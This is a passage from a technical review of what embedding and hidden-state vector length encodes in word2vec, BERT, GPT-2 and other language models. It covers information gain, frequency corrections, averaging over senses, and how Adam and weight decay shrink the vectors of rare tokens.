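Repeating the experiment on 2.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia gave similar results after 100 epochs. With only 10 epochs of training, the linear relation was absent, and among words with fewer than 100 occurrences, the rarer ones had shorter vectors. Oyama and colleagues note that a curve of this shape also appeared in earlier work, including Schakel and Wilson's on physics abstracts, and they attribute it to insufficient training. Their word vectors start out very short, at about 0.017 on average, and a rare word's vector gets few updates that could lengthen it.

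Incomplete training may explain why frequency directly affected vector length in the pseudoword experiments. At the SGNS optimum, a word's vector depends only on the distribution of its neighbours, so two pseudowords with the same contexts should have equally long vectors, but Wilson and Schakel found that the more frequent one had the longer vector. If neither vector had finished growing, the more frequent pseudoword's vector would be longer because it had received more updates. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the pseudowords for longer.

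Training for 100 epochs is unusual, and on Wikipedia it took about eight days. But the relation also appeared in two published sets of vectors that other researchers had trained for five and two epochs. Oyama and colleagues checked these sets only on words that occur at least 10,000 times. Such a word comes up at least 20,000 times over two epochs, while a word that occurs 50 times comes up only 500 times over ten epochs.

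### Why rare words seem more informative than they are

Word frequency also biases estimates of information gain. A word that occurs ten times in text8 has only about 200 neighbouring tokens, too few to represent a vocabulary of 254,000 words. Suppose one of the 200 is a word that makes up one token in 100,000 of the corpus. Its estimated share of the neighbours is 1 in 200, which is 500 times its overall share, and it adds $\frac{1}{200}\log 500 \approx 0.03$ nats to the estimate. About 30 such chance neighbours add roughly one nat. A rare word would therefore seem informative even if it occurred at random places in the text.

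To measure this error, Oyama and colleagues shuffled all the words of the corpus. Each word keeps its frequency, but its neighbours are now unrelated to it, so its true information gain is zero and any gain the formula still gives is sampling error. They averaged this error over ten shuffled corpora and subtracted it from the original estimate. The error was very large for rare words and accounted for much of the rise in information gain as frequency falls. Some of that rise is real, because rare words often belong to particular subjects.

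Applying the same method to vector lengths would have required too much computation, because new vectors would have to be trained on every shuffled corpus. Instead, Oyama and colleagues grouped words of similar frequency, with at least 50 words in a group, and subtracted the group's 3rd percentile of squared length from the squared length of each word. This method assumes that at each frequency a few words have nearly random contexts. That seems doubtful for rare words, and if it is false for them, the correction also removes some real information.

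### Keywords, proper nouns and broader terms

In one set of tests, Oyama and colleagues looked for the keywords of documents in 15 English collections. They ranked each document's words by information gain multiplied by the number of occurrences, using only that document as the corpus. Each document's score was one divided by the rank of the first correct keyword. They averaged the scores over each collection and multiplied by 100.

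Information gain beat the alternatives, including simple word counts, on ten of the 15 collections. Its widest lead over counts was on a set of 30 articles, where it scored 36.9 against 15.9. It lost on citeulike180, Schutz2008, kdd, Inspec and www. On kdd it scored 10.1, level with a random ordering, while counts scored 18.3. Kdd, Inspec and www are the three collections of abstracts, and information gain probably lost on them because an abstract has too few words for a reliable estimate of a word's neighbours. These tests are not direct evidence about vector length, because a single document is too short to train vectors on.

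A test on text8 examined whether measures including vector length and entropy separate proper nouns from other words. For length, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen proper noun scores higher than a randomly chosen verb or adjective. Entropy is lower for words with more predictable neighbours, so its AUC is the probability that the proper noun scores lower. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

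| Measure | Against verbs, raw | Against verbs, corrected | Against adjectives, raw | Against adjectives, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length | 0.656 | 0.842 | 0.626 | 0.728 |
| Information gain | 0.651 | 0.826 | 0.613 | 0.699 |
| Entropy of neighbours | 0.582 | 0.715 | 0.581 | 0.645 |

The correction helped every measure, and length did slightly better than the information gain it is supposed to approximate. The labels were imperfect because text8 is all in lower case, so words like "storm", "haven" and "comfort" counted as proper nouns. Such words tended to have low information gain.

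The last test used hypernym pairs, in which one word is a broader term for the other, such as "cat" and "munchkin" (a breed of cat). The broader term should fit more contexts and so have a lower information gain. It is also usually the more frequent word, so frequency alone is a strong baseline. Oyama and colleagues therefore split the pairs from four datasets into those where the broader term was more frequent and those where it was less frequent, then averaged the accuracy on the two groups. They also tested SLQS, an existing method that compares the entropies of the words most strongly associated with each term.

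| Measure | Broader term more frequent | Broader term rarer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| SLQS, raw | 82.7% | 42.8% | 62.8% |
| SLQS, corrected | 50.4% | 69.1% | 59.7% |
| Information gain, raw | 96.5% | 17.8% | 57.2% |
| Information gain, corrected | 65.9% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| Squared length, raw | 94.1% | 24.9% | 59.5% |
| Squared length, corrected | 75.9% | 61.8% | 68.8% |

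The raw measures mostly pick the more frequent word. Corrected length has the best average and beats chance in both halves, so it carries information besides frequency. But where the broader term is rarer, corrected SLQS beats corrected length on three of the four datasets.

Correcting squared length for word frequency makes it slightly less accurate at identifying the broader term in a pair. Counting all 8,158 pairs equally, raw squared length gets 72% right and corrected squared length 70%. The correction removes a useful clue, since the broader term is the more frequent word in about two thirds of the pairs and frequency alone gets 67% right.

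### The argument from pointwise mutual information

An older line of reasoning connects squared length with self-information instead. Levy and Goldberg's analysis starts from the same SGNS optimum, but draws the $k$ noise words per real pair from the unigram distribution itself. Taking logarithms then gives

$$u_w \cdot v_{w'} = \log\frac{p(w,w')}{p(w)\,p(w')} - \log k.$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Amigó, Ghajari and colleagues (2025), in *On the Correspondence between the Squared Norm and Information Content*, set out the argument that others have drawn from this. If both words are the same, the dot product becomes a squared length, and

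$$\|u_w\|^2 \approx \mathrm{PMI}(w,w) = -\log p(w).$$

The conclusion doesn't follow from Levy and Goldberg's formula. The formula gives the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, which SGNS trains separately, whereas a squared length is the dot product of a word vector with itself. The second equality also requires $p(w,w) = p(w)$. In SGNS, $p(w,w)$ is the probability that a pair of neighbours consists of $w$ twice, which equals $p(w)$ only if every neighbour of $w$ is another $w$. If a word is as common near itself as elsewhere, its PMI with itself is zero, whatever its frequency.

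The second problem is clear in the model of text by Arora and colleagues, which has only one vector per word. The dot product of two word vectors, divided by $d$, again approximates their PMI. But squared length rises with log frequency in this model, so a word's PMI with itself also rises with frequency, whereas the argument works only if it falls.

The data also fit information gain better than self-information. On text8, self-information accounted for about 40% of the variation in squared length, less than half as much as information gain did. Self-information depends only on a word's frequency, so it alone can't explain why diluting a pseudoword's contexts shortened its vector at a fixed frequency, or why proper nouns still stood out after the frequency correction.

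Amigó and colleagues report a correlation of 0.997 between self-information and squared length in word2vec vectors, but this is a correlation between group averages. For the 5,000 most frequent words of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, they at first found very low correlations. They attributed these to differences between Brown and the text used to train the vectors, since a name can be rare in one corpus and common in the other. So they sorted the words into bands of similar self-information and correlated the averages of the bands. The result shows that average length rises as words get rarer. But words of equal frequency, such as "Angeles" and "meanwhile" in the earlier example, would fall into the same band, and averaging hides any difference between them.

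There remains the question of why length should rise with informativeness in SGNS but with frequency in Arora and colleagues' model. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, trace the difference to the starting point of each model's predictions. Both have the form

$$p(w|c) \propto \pi(w)\,e^{w \cdot c},$$

where $w$ and $c$ in the exponent are the vectors of a word and its context. In Arora and colleagues' model, $\pi$ is the same for all words, so the vector for "the" has to be long to make the word common. In SGNS, $\pi$ already follows word frequency because frequent words are also frequent as noise. The vectors only need to encode how a context changes a word's probability, and for "the" it hardly changes at all.

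Yokoi and colleagues also show that processing vectors after training can produce the SGNS pattern. They took published vectors from GloVe, a method that fits word vectors to co-occurrence counts, and applied whitening, which centres vectors and equalizes their spread in all directions. Among the 500 most frequent words, length rose with self-information when the whitening weighted each word by its frequency, but not when it weighted all words equally.

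## What averaging over senses, contexts and texts does to length

Schakel and Wilson attributed the short vector for "may" to the shortening effect of averaging. The same effect appears when researchers average a word's hidden states over many sentences or the token vectors of a whole text.

Suppose a word has several senses, and sense $i$ has the vector $s_i$ and accounts for a share $p_i$ of the word's occurrences. The squared length of the weighted average is

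$$\Big\|\sum_i p_i s_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\,\|s_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} p_i p_j\, s_i \cdot s_j.$$

If the sense vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the dot products are zero and the length is $\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$. (The same square root appears in the length of a count vector, where every possible neighbour has its own axis.)

| Senses | Length of the average |
|---|---|
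| Two, split 90/10 | 0.91 |
| Two, equally common | 0.71 |
| Ten, one with 91% and nine with 1% each | 0.91 |
| Ten, equally common | 0.32 |

The number of senses in a dictionary therefore predicts little by itself, because a rare sense hardly shortens the vector.

The senses of a real word probably have something in common. If every pair of sense vectors has cosine $c$, the average of $k$ equally common senses has squared length $\frac{1}{k} + (1-\frac{1}{k})\,c$. With $c = 0.5$, the length is 0.87 for two senses and 0.74 for ten, and it stays above $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ however many senses there are.

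### Is a word vector an average of sense vectors?

Word2vec and GloVe don't compute averages of sense vectors, so it isn't obvious that this arithmetic applies to them. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that it does, using a variant of their earlier model of text with a drifting topic vector. They first prove that a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. Each occurrence of "tie" belongs to one sense, such as the piece of clothing or the drawn match. The average over all occurrences is then a weighted average over the senses, and a linear transformation leaves the weights unchanged. With two senses that occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times,

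$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_2.$$

To test this, they merged random pairs of words in Wikipedia into pseudowords, whose two "senses" had known vectors. With ten pairs, the trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted ones. When they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the cosine was still 0.77.

The prediction was less accurate for length. In the ten-pair test, the squared distance between the trained and predicted vectors averaged 0.29 times the squared length of the predicted vector. If the lengths had matched, a cosine of 0.91 would have given $2(1-0.91) = 0.18$, so the lengths must have differed too. This measure doesn't show whether the trained vectors were longer or shorter than predicted.

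A second test used WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words with definitions and example sentences. Arora and colleagues turned the text for each sense into a vector, then measured the cosine between a word's vector and the span of its sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, whereas a random vector with 300 components would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the span of three others. But such a span contains vectors of every length, so the result supports only the theory's claim about direction.

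Theory also gives reason to doubt the prediction for length. In this kind of model, frequent words have long vectors, and an ambiguous word is more frequent than any one of its senses. If its senses are equally common, its vector should therefore be longer than any of theirs, but averaging two perpendicular vectors of equal length gives one 29% shorter than either. The proof assumes that the model fits both the ambiguous word and its separate senses, which cannot be exactly true.

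For SGNS, we can estimate the shortening from information gain instead. An ambiguous word's neighbours are a mixture of its senses' neighbours, and KL divergence is convex, so the word's information gain cannot exceed the weighted average for its senses. Suppose two equally common senses each have a gain of 3 nats and share no neighbours. The word's gain is then $3 - \log 2 \approx 2.3$ nats. If squared length is proportional to information gain, the word's vector is only about 12% shorter than those of its senses. The averaging rule is accurate for SGNS when the senses lie close to the unigram baseline, but it can exaggerate the shortening for more distinctive senses.

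### Many senses or many contexts

The word "the" has one of the shortest vectors in the physics corpus, though it isn't highly ambiguous. Random contexts also shortened the vectors of Wilson and Schakel's pseudowords without giving the words new senses. Both cases suggest that the variety of a word's contexts affects vector length more than its number of senses does.

Hidden states provide a more direct test, because a model produces a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the self-similarity of words in the language models ELMo, GPT-2 and BERT. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine between its hidden states in different sentences. Stop words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values in every layer. Ethayarajh concluded that a word's hidden states vary because it appears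 in a variety of contexts, rather than because it has several senses (polysemy).

Self-similarity determines the length of an average. If we scale a word's $n$ hidden states to length 1 and call their self-similarity $s$, their mean has length $l$, where

$$l^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)s.$$

So the stop words also have short mean vectors. The $1/n$ term is a sampling effect that makes the mean of a few vectors longer than the mean of many. It matters for a word with ten occurrences but not for one with thousands.

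Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *A New Formulation of Zipf’s Meaning-Frequency Law through Contextual Diversity*, convert $l$ into a measure of contextual diversity:

$$v = \frac{1-l^2}{l\,(d-l^2)}.$$

With $d = 1{,}024$ components, as in the larger BERT model, shortening the mean from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the diversity $v$ from about 0.0002 to 0.0007. When words were grouped into bins of 100 by frequency rank, diversity rose with frequency roughly as a power law. In American English from the 2000s the exponent was 0.056, so a word ten times as frequent has about 14% more diversity. Random vectors gave an exponent of 0.5, because the mean of $n$ random unit vectors has a length of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Even very common words are therefore used far more consistently than would be expected by chance. The power law depends on the model, however, and disappeared in small versions of BERT and in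 a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters.

Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii found that a word's diversity correlated with its number of WordNet senses in the two largest BERT models (0.42 and 0.47), but not in the smallest (−0.05). *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (Ehara, 2026) gives examples that show why the correlation isn't higher. "Colitis" and "debtor" have one sense each and low diversity, at 0.00010 and 0.00012. "Articulate" has seven senses and a diversity of 0.00074, while "mark" has 30 senses but a slightly lower diversity, 0.00072. In a case study in *Lost in Context?* (2022), "second" was among the words whose BERT vectors varied least and "pictorial" among those that varied most, though each had two senses in the dataset. The words that varied least were all at the start of a sentence, so position may also have affected the result.

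Averaging can also distort a statistical comparison of two words. A permutation test pools their hidden states and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups. Each group then mixes vectors from both words, so its mean can be short even if both words are used very consistently. Before shuffling, Ehara reflects one word's vectors so that the two words' means point the same way. In one test on 300 pairs of words with nearly equal diversity, this cut false positives from 12 to 8.

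### Squared length of the mean, plus variance

When researchers keep the original lengths of the hidden states, an exact identity connects them. Let $x$ be a token's hidden state in a random context and $\mu$ the mean over contexts. Writing $x = \mu + (x-\mu)$ and expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + 2\,\mu\cdot\mathbb{E}[x-\mu] + \mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|^2.$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. With $Q$ for the mean squared length, $M$ for the squared length of the mean and $V$ for the variance summed over all components, this is

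$$Q = M + V.$$

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, computed these quantities from about 739,000 sentences of books. Here are five tokens from the sixth layer of the smaller BERT model:

| Token | Occurrences | $Q$ | $M$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 94,718 | 441.0 | 273.9 | 167.1 |
| once | 5,022 | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 |
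| winked | 229 | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 |
| jewel | 157 | 500.2 | 292.7 | 207.5 |
| wisconsin | 10 | 488.7 | 401.6 | 87.1 |

"Once" and "winked" have hidden states of about the same length, roughly 22, but their mean vectors have lengths of 15.5 and 20.1. Across the vocabulary, $M$ tends to fall and $V$ to rise with frequency. "Jewel" shows how loose that trend is, since it is far rarer than "his" but varies more. (With only ten occurrences, the variance of "wisconsin" comes out about 10% too low, which is too little to change the picture.)

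Yamagiwa and Shimodaira report a strong trade-off in which tokens with shorter means have higher variance. They fitted a line to $V$ against $M$ for two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and GPT-2. In the middle layer of the larger RoBERTa model, the slope was −1.008 and $R^2$ was 0.999. The BERT models and the smaller RoBERTa also had slopes close to −1 in their middle layers. In the GPT-2 models, the steepest slope was about −0.2 and the highest $R^2$ was around 0.5.

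Some of this follows from arithmetic. Because $V = Q - M$, the slope of $V$ on $M$ is always

$$-1 + \frac{\text{Cov}(Q,M)}{\text{Var}(M)}.$$

If $Q$ is the same for every token, the identity forces a slope of −1 and a perfect fit, whatever the model has learned about language, but if $Q$ varies, the identity alone allows any slope. GPT-2's slope of −0.2 means that $Q$ rises by about 0.8 for each unit of $M$, so tokens with longer mean vectors mostly have longer hidden states too. The empirical finding is therefore that $Q$ hardly varies in BERT and RoBERTa.

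The most likely reason is normalization, as Yamagiwa and Shimodaira point out. BERT and RoBERTa apply LayerNorm at the end of every layer, so the measured hidden states have just been normalized to nearly the same length. GPT-2 applies it before each layer's computations and adds the results to the residual stream, which can then grow to different lengths for different tokens. Normalization doesn't explain everything, since $Q$ varies least in the middle layers even though every layer of BERT has a LayerNorm. But the near-perfect line in RoBERTa is mostly a consequence of the architecture, and each token's position on the line reflects what the model has learned.

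Yamagiwa and Shimodaira interpret a large $M$ as strong meaning, citing the work on information gain. This is a looser use of the idea than in SGNS, where a word's vector is a parameter that the model multiplies with others. The length of the average describes how BERT represents a word, but BERT can't use it in any later step because it never averages a token's hidden states over thousands of sentences.

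If a token appeared in every kind of context, its mean vector would approach the mean of all hidden states rather than zero. That overall mean is large in many models. Ethayarajh found that in GPT-2, the cosine similarity between two random words averaged about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

### From words to texts

Amigó and colleagues ask whether the squared length of a text's vector is proportional to the self-information $I$ of the whole text. They prove that two conditions are sufficient. First, $I$ must be a strictly increasing, smooth function of the vector's length. Second, each component must contribute to $I$ separately, so that $I$ is a sum of functions $g_i(x_i)$. Writing the first condition as $I = F(\|x\|^2)$ and differentiating both expressions by $x_i$ gives

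$$2x_i\,F'(\|x\|^2) = g_i'(x_i).$$

The right side depends only on $x_i$, so $F'$ cannot change when the other components do. $F'$ must therefore be a constant $c$, so $I = c\,\|x\|^2$.

The proof is correct, but its first condition already assumes that length determines self-information. The theorem only adds that the relation must involve the square. As evidence for the second condition, Amigó and colleagues report low average correlations between components, from 0.045 in word2vec to 0.127 in ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. But low correlation is much weaker than the condition. Vectors spread evenly over a sphere have uncorrelated components, but they all have the same length, so their length carries no information.

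For single words, the correlation between squared length and self-information was 0.985 in BERT and ModernBERT and 0.971 in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1. Like the figure for word2vec, these correlations were calculated from the averages of frequency bands. Each is the best result from several ways of combining a word's tokens.

The probability of a whole text is harder to estimate, so Amigó and colleagues used the constant entropy rate hypothesis, which goes back to Claude Shannon. Under this hypothesis, each further word adds about the same amount of information on average, so a text's self-information should rise linearly with the number of words. They sampled 100 news-like web texts at each token count from 1 to 2,000 (up to 510 for BERT) and checked whether the squared length of the text vectors also rose linearly. Some of these vectors combine all the token vectors, while others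 are the final hidden state of one special token, placed at the start of the text in BERT and ModernBERT and at the end in LLaMA.

| Text vector | Squared length as the number of tokens grows |
|---|---|
| Sum of token vectors | Rises faster and faster |
| Average of token vectors | Falls |
| Sum divided by $\sqrt{n}$ | Rises in a straight line |
| BERT, start token | Slows, then stops rising after 300 to 400 tokens |
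| ModernBERT, start token | Rises sharply, then roughly in a straight line |
| LLaMA 3.1, end token | Levels off at about 100 tokens |

The first three patterns held in every model. Amigó and colleagues suggest that the vector for BERT's start token stops growing because over 90% of BERT's training texts had at most 128 tokens. They rescaled each curve to run from its own minimum to its own maximum, so the curves show the shape of a change but not its size. This matters for BERT because LayerNorm allows vector length to change only slightly.

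They recommend dividing the sum by $\sqrt{n}$, since it gives the straight line that the hypothesis calls for.

### Why the straight line depends on a non-zero mean

To derive these patterns, Amigó and colleagues divide the sum of $n$ token vectors by $n^\gamma$ and replace each token vector by the mean $m$. The squared length is then $n^{2-2\gamma}\,\|m\|^2$, which grows quadratically with $n$ for the plain sum ($\gamma = 0$) and linearly for $\gamma = \frac{1}{2}$. For the average ($\gamma = 1$), this formula gives a constant length, but they state that the length decreases, as it did in their experiments.

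What is missing is the variance. If the token vectors are independent draws with mean $m$ and total variance $V$, the identity $Q = M + V$ applied to their sum gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{n^{\gamma}}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\Big\|^2 = n^{2-2\gamma}\,\|m\|^2 + n^{1-2\gamma}\,V.$$

For the average, the second term is $V/n$, which explains the fall. The table below compares two sets of token vectors, both with a mean squared length of 10. In the first set, the mean vector has squared length 1 and the variance is 9. The second set is centred, so its mean vector is zero and its variance is 10.

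| Tokens | Sum | Sum divided by $\sqrt{n}$ | Average | Sum, centred | Sum divided by $\sqrt{n}$, centred | Average, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 190 | 19 | 1.9 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,900 | 109 | 1.09 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

If the token vectors are centred and uncorrelated, the squared length of their plain sum already grows linearly with the number of tokens $n$, and dividing the sum by $\sqrt{n}$ removes that growth. So the recommended method works only because the token vectors share a non-zero mean. Subtracting that mean after training does not change how much information a text contains.

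Hidden states usually have a non-zero mean, and in models like GPT-2 it is large. The mean of static vectors varies more. In Schakel and Wilson's physics corpus, random pairs of words had an average cosine of 0.23, but in vectors trained on Wikipedia the cosines centred on zero. Even with the Wikipedia vectors, the mean over running text may not be zero, because a few very frequent words make up so much of any text. If the tokens in a text share a topic, their dot products also tend to be positive, so the squared length of their plain sum grows faster than linearly with the number of tokens, even after centring.

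A straight line is weak evidence about information in any case. If a text repeats one word a hundred times, dividing the sum of its static vectors by $\sqrt{n}$ gives a vector whose squared length also grows in a straight line with $n$, though the later repetitions add almost no information. Another method that Amigó and colleagues tested sets the text's squared length to the sum of its tokens' squared lengths, which gives roughly a straight line for any vectors whose average squared length stays steady, including random ones.

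The hypothesis is also in dispute, since an earlier study that Amigó and colleagues cite found no clear evidence for it using probabilities from GPT-2. A better test would compare each text's squared vector length with its probability. Amigó and colleagues left this out because the probabilities of long sequences are hard to estimate from a corpus, but a language model can compute them by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to successive tokens. The most useful comparison would be between texts with the same number of tokens, because token count could not then explain differences in squared length.

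## How training gives frequent and rare tokens different lengths

A language model has two vectors for each token in its vocabulary. The input row is the token's starting vector when it appears in the text. The model uses the output row, which belongs to the unembedding matrix, to compute the token's logit when predicting what comes next. Some models store the two rows separately, while others use one matrix for both, which is called weight tying. Both rows start random, so any relation between their length and token frequency comes from training.

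### Pulls, pushes and decay

Suppose the correct next token is $t$. The model's loss is $-\log p_t$, and its gradient with respect to the output row of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=t])\,y,$$

where $y$ is the normalized hidden state and $\mathbb{1}[i=t]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves each row against its gradient by a step that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. So the correct token's row moves toward $y$ by $\eta(1-p_t)\,y$, and every other row moves away from it by $\eta p_i\,y$.

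For example, a model that has learned how common each token is but ignores context predicts the same probabilities at every position. Over a million positions, the pulls and pushes on three of its tokens add up as follows, in multiples of $\eta$ times a typical hidden state.

| Token | Predicted probability | Times correct | Total pull | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
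| Rare | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never seen | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

For the first two tokens, the pulls and pushes are equally large but do not cancel, because they follow different hidden states. Let $f_i$ be the token's frequency, $\bar y_i$ the average hidden state at positions where it is correct, and $\bar y$ the average over all positions. After $N$ positions, the row has moved by

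$$\Delta w_i = \eta N f_i\,(\bar y_i - \bar y).$$

Length therefore depends on the token's frequency and on how distinctive its contexts are, the same two factors as in word2vec.

Training only pushes a never-seen token's row away from the hidden states, and these pushes weaken as the token's probability falls. If every hidden state were equal to $\bar y$ and the other logits stayed fixed, the token's logit would fall by about $\log(1+kn)$ in $n$ steps, where $k = \eta\|\bar y\|^2 p_0$ and $p_0$ is the token's starting probability. Each further tenfold drop in probability would take ten times as many steps as the one before.

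Most training recipes also include weight decay, which multiplies each row by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. The row stops changing, on average, when decay balances the gradient:

$$\lambda w_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{1}[i=t]-p_i)\,y\big].$$

For a rare token, the right side is tiny. If $\lambda = 0.1$, hidden states have length 30, and the token's frequency and average predicted probability are both one in a million, its output row can be no longer than 0.0006. Real language models don't have this limit, because they are rarely trained with plain gradient descent.

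### The common drift of rare tokens

In 2019, Jun Gao and colleagues described language models whose token vectors had crowded into a narrow cone, and called this the representation degeneration problem. One explanation is that at each position, training pushes the vector of every token except the correct next one away from the same hidden state. Rare tokens are seldom the correct one, so their vectors get few pulls in the other direction and drift the same way. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supports the idea that rare tokens are responsible, since freezing their vectors during training reduced the problem for the whole vocabulary.

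But the pushes alone cannot explain a shift of the whole vocabulary. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) points out that the gradients of all the rows sum to zero at every position, because the single pull is exactly as large as all the pushes together. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, the average row therefore stays where it started.

Most language models are trained with the optimizer Adam, which breaks this balance. For each number in the matrix, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and changes the number by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes the steps similar in size whether the gradients are large or small, so even the tiny gradients on rare tokens produce sizeable steps. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, trained a classifier with 512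 classes, 128 of which never occurred. Adam moved the average row by 0.66, while SGD moved it only by rounding error.

In an untied model without weight decay, this common shift does not affect predictions. Adding the same vector $u$ to every output row adds $u \cdot y$ to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. But the shift does change the rows' lengths, and it can change which row is longer. For example, adding (−3, 0) to the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0, 0) and (−3, 1).

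### Why Adam underestimates rare tokens

Kar also found an effect that does change predictions, in which a rare token's probability settles below its true frequency. For such a token, $v$ is largest just after the token appears and shrinks during the long gap that follows. Adam therefore divides the one large pull by a large number and the later pushes by smaller and smaller ones, which gives the pushes too much influence.

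Kar calculated the size of this bias for a token that appears at regular intervals, using RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of the gradient. When the intervals are long, the predicted probability divided by the true frequency is about

$$\frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{f_i B},$$

where $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch and $\beta_2$ sets how slowly $v$ forgets old gradients. The ratio is 77% at $\kappa = 1$, 22% at $\kappa = 5$ and 3% at $\kappa = 10$. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and batches of 4,096 tokens, $\kappa$ is above 1 for every token rarer than about 12 in a million.

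When tokens appeared at random intervals and $\kappa$ was large, the bias was stronger than the formula predicts. Kar also trained a small language model on synthetic data. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the model trained with Adam typically predicted tokens that occurred less than once in 20 batches at about 7% of their true frequency, compared with 80% for SGD. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 almost removed the bias. The half of the vocabulary that never occurred in the data ended with a typical probability per token of one in 700,000 under SGD and one in 800 billion under Adam.

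Large models train on batches of millions of tokens, so the bias should affect only their rarest tokens. Kar measured logits and probabilities rather than length, and the effect on length could go either way. To lower a token's logit, training can move its row against the typical hidden state. This lengthens a row that points away from the hidden state and shortens one that points toward it.

### Input rows that only decay

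Input rows train differently because each one receives a gradient only when its token appears in the current batch, as Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) note in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*. They followed Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B through training and found that the vectors of rare words kept traces of their random starting values, while those of the most frequent words lost them completely. Their distance measure ignores length, so this is evidence about the pattern of a vector's components rather than its length.

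If a token never appears, weight decay is the only thing that acts on its input row. After $T$ steps its length is

$$\|e_T\| = \|e_0\|\prod_{s=1}^{T}(1-\eta_s\lambda) \approx \|e_0\|\,e^{-\lambda\sum_s \eta_s}.$$

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks this formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with public training data. The model trained for about 1.22 million steps with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a peak learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-4}$. At the peak rate, decay halves the length of an unused row about every 17,000 steps. The exponent would have been about −49 if the learning rate had stayed at its peak, but the rate fell gradually over the run, and Liu and colleagues put the exponent between −26 and −27. A row that started with length 0.9 should therefore end near $3 \times 10^{-12}$.

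In the finished model, 251 input rows had lengths below $10^{-6}$, and 250 of these lay between $3.23 \times 10^{-12}$ and $3.50 \times 10^{-12}$. The lengths of these 250 rows varied by 1.6%, about as much as those of newly drawn random vectors, which suggests that decay had shrunk them all by the same factor. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did occur had an input row with a length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample is less than a hundredth of a percent of the training run, so the missing tokens could have occurred a few times elsewhere. The narrow range of lengths is better evidence that the 250 tokens never occurred, because even one update would have moved a row out of that range.

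Liu and colleagues also tested the cause by training four small models with 500 unused tokens each. The input rows for these tokens shrank by the predicted factor in the untied model with weight decay. They kept a normal length when the matrices were tied or when decay was turned off for the token vectors. The same split appeared in a survey of 291 published models, where 67 of the 190 untied models but none of the 101 tied models had an input row shorter than $10^{-6}$ for at least one token that the tokenizer can produce.

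Tying the input and output matrices protects the rows of unused tokens from ending up near zero, because the output-side gradient acts on every row at every position. In untied models, only the output rows get this gradient, so a token can have a near-zero input row and an output row of fairly ordinary length. Liu and colleagues examined 979 tokens with near-zero input rows from different models, and 92% of them had output rows at least 0.3 times as long as the vocabulary median.

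### What near-zero and under-trained rows do

Normalization usually removes differences in length, but a near-zero embedding row is so short that the constant $\epsilon$ in RMSNorm matters. In a transformer, attention adds vectors of normal size from earlier tokens, so the hidden state recovers within one layer unless the token comes first in the text. Recovery can take longer in gated models such as Mamba, which carry earlier text forward in a running state. Many of them multiply what they read from that state by a factor computed from the current token, and this factor is nearly zero when the token's embedding is. The hidden state can then stay tiny for several layers, and each RMSNorm multiplies the gradient by up to 1,000 during backpropagation.

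When Liu and colleagues trained the gated model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on Telugu text, these gradients overflowed on about 20% of steps, and the model learned nothing from those batches. Limiting the input matrix's gradient separately from the rest solved the problem and lowered perplexity from 13.44 to 13.04. Each near-zero row then grew to a length of about $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$ in a single step, because Adam takes a sizeable step however small the gradient is.

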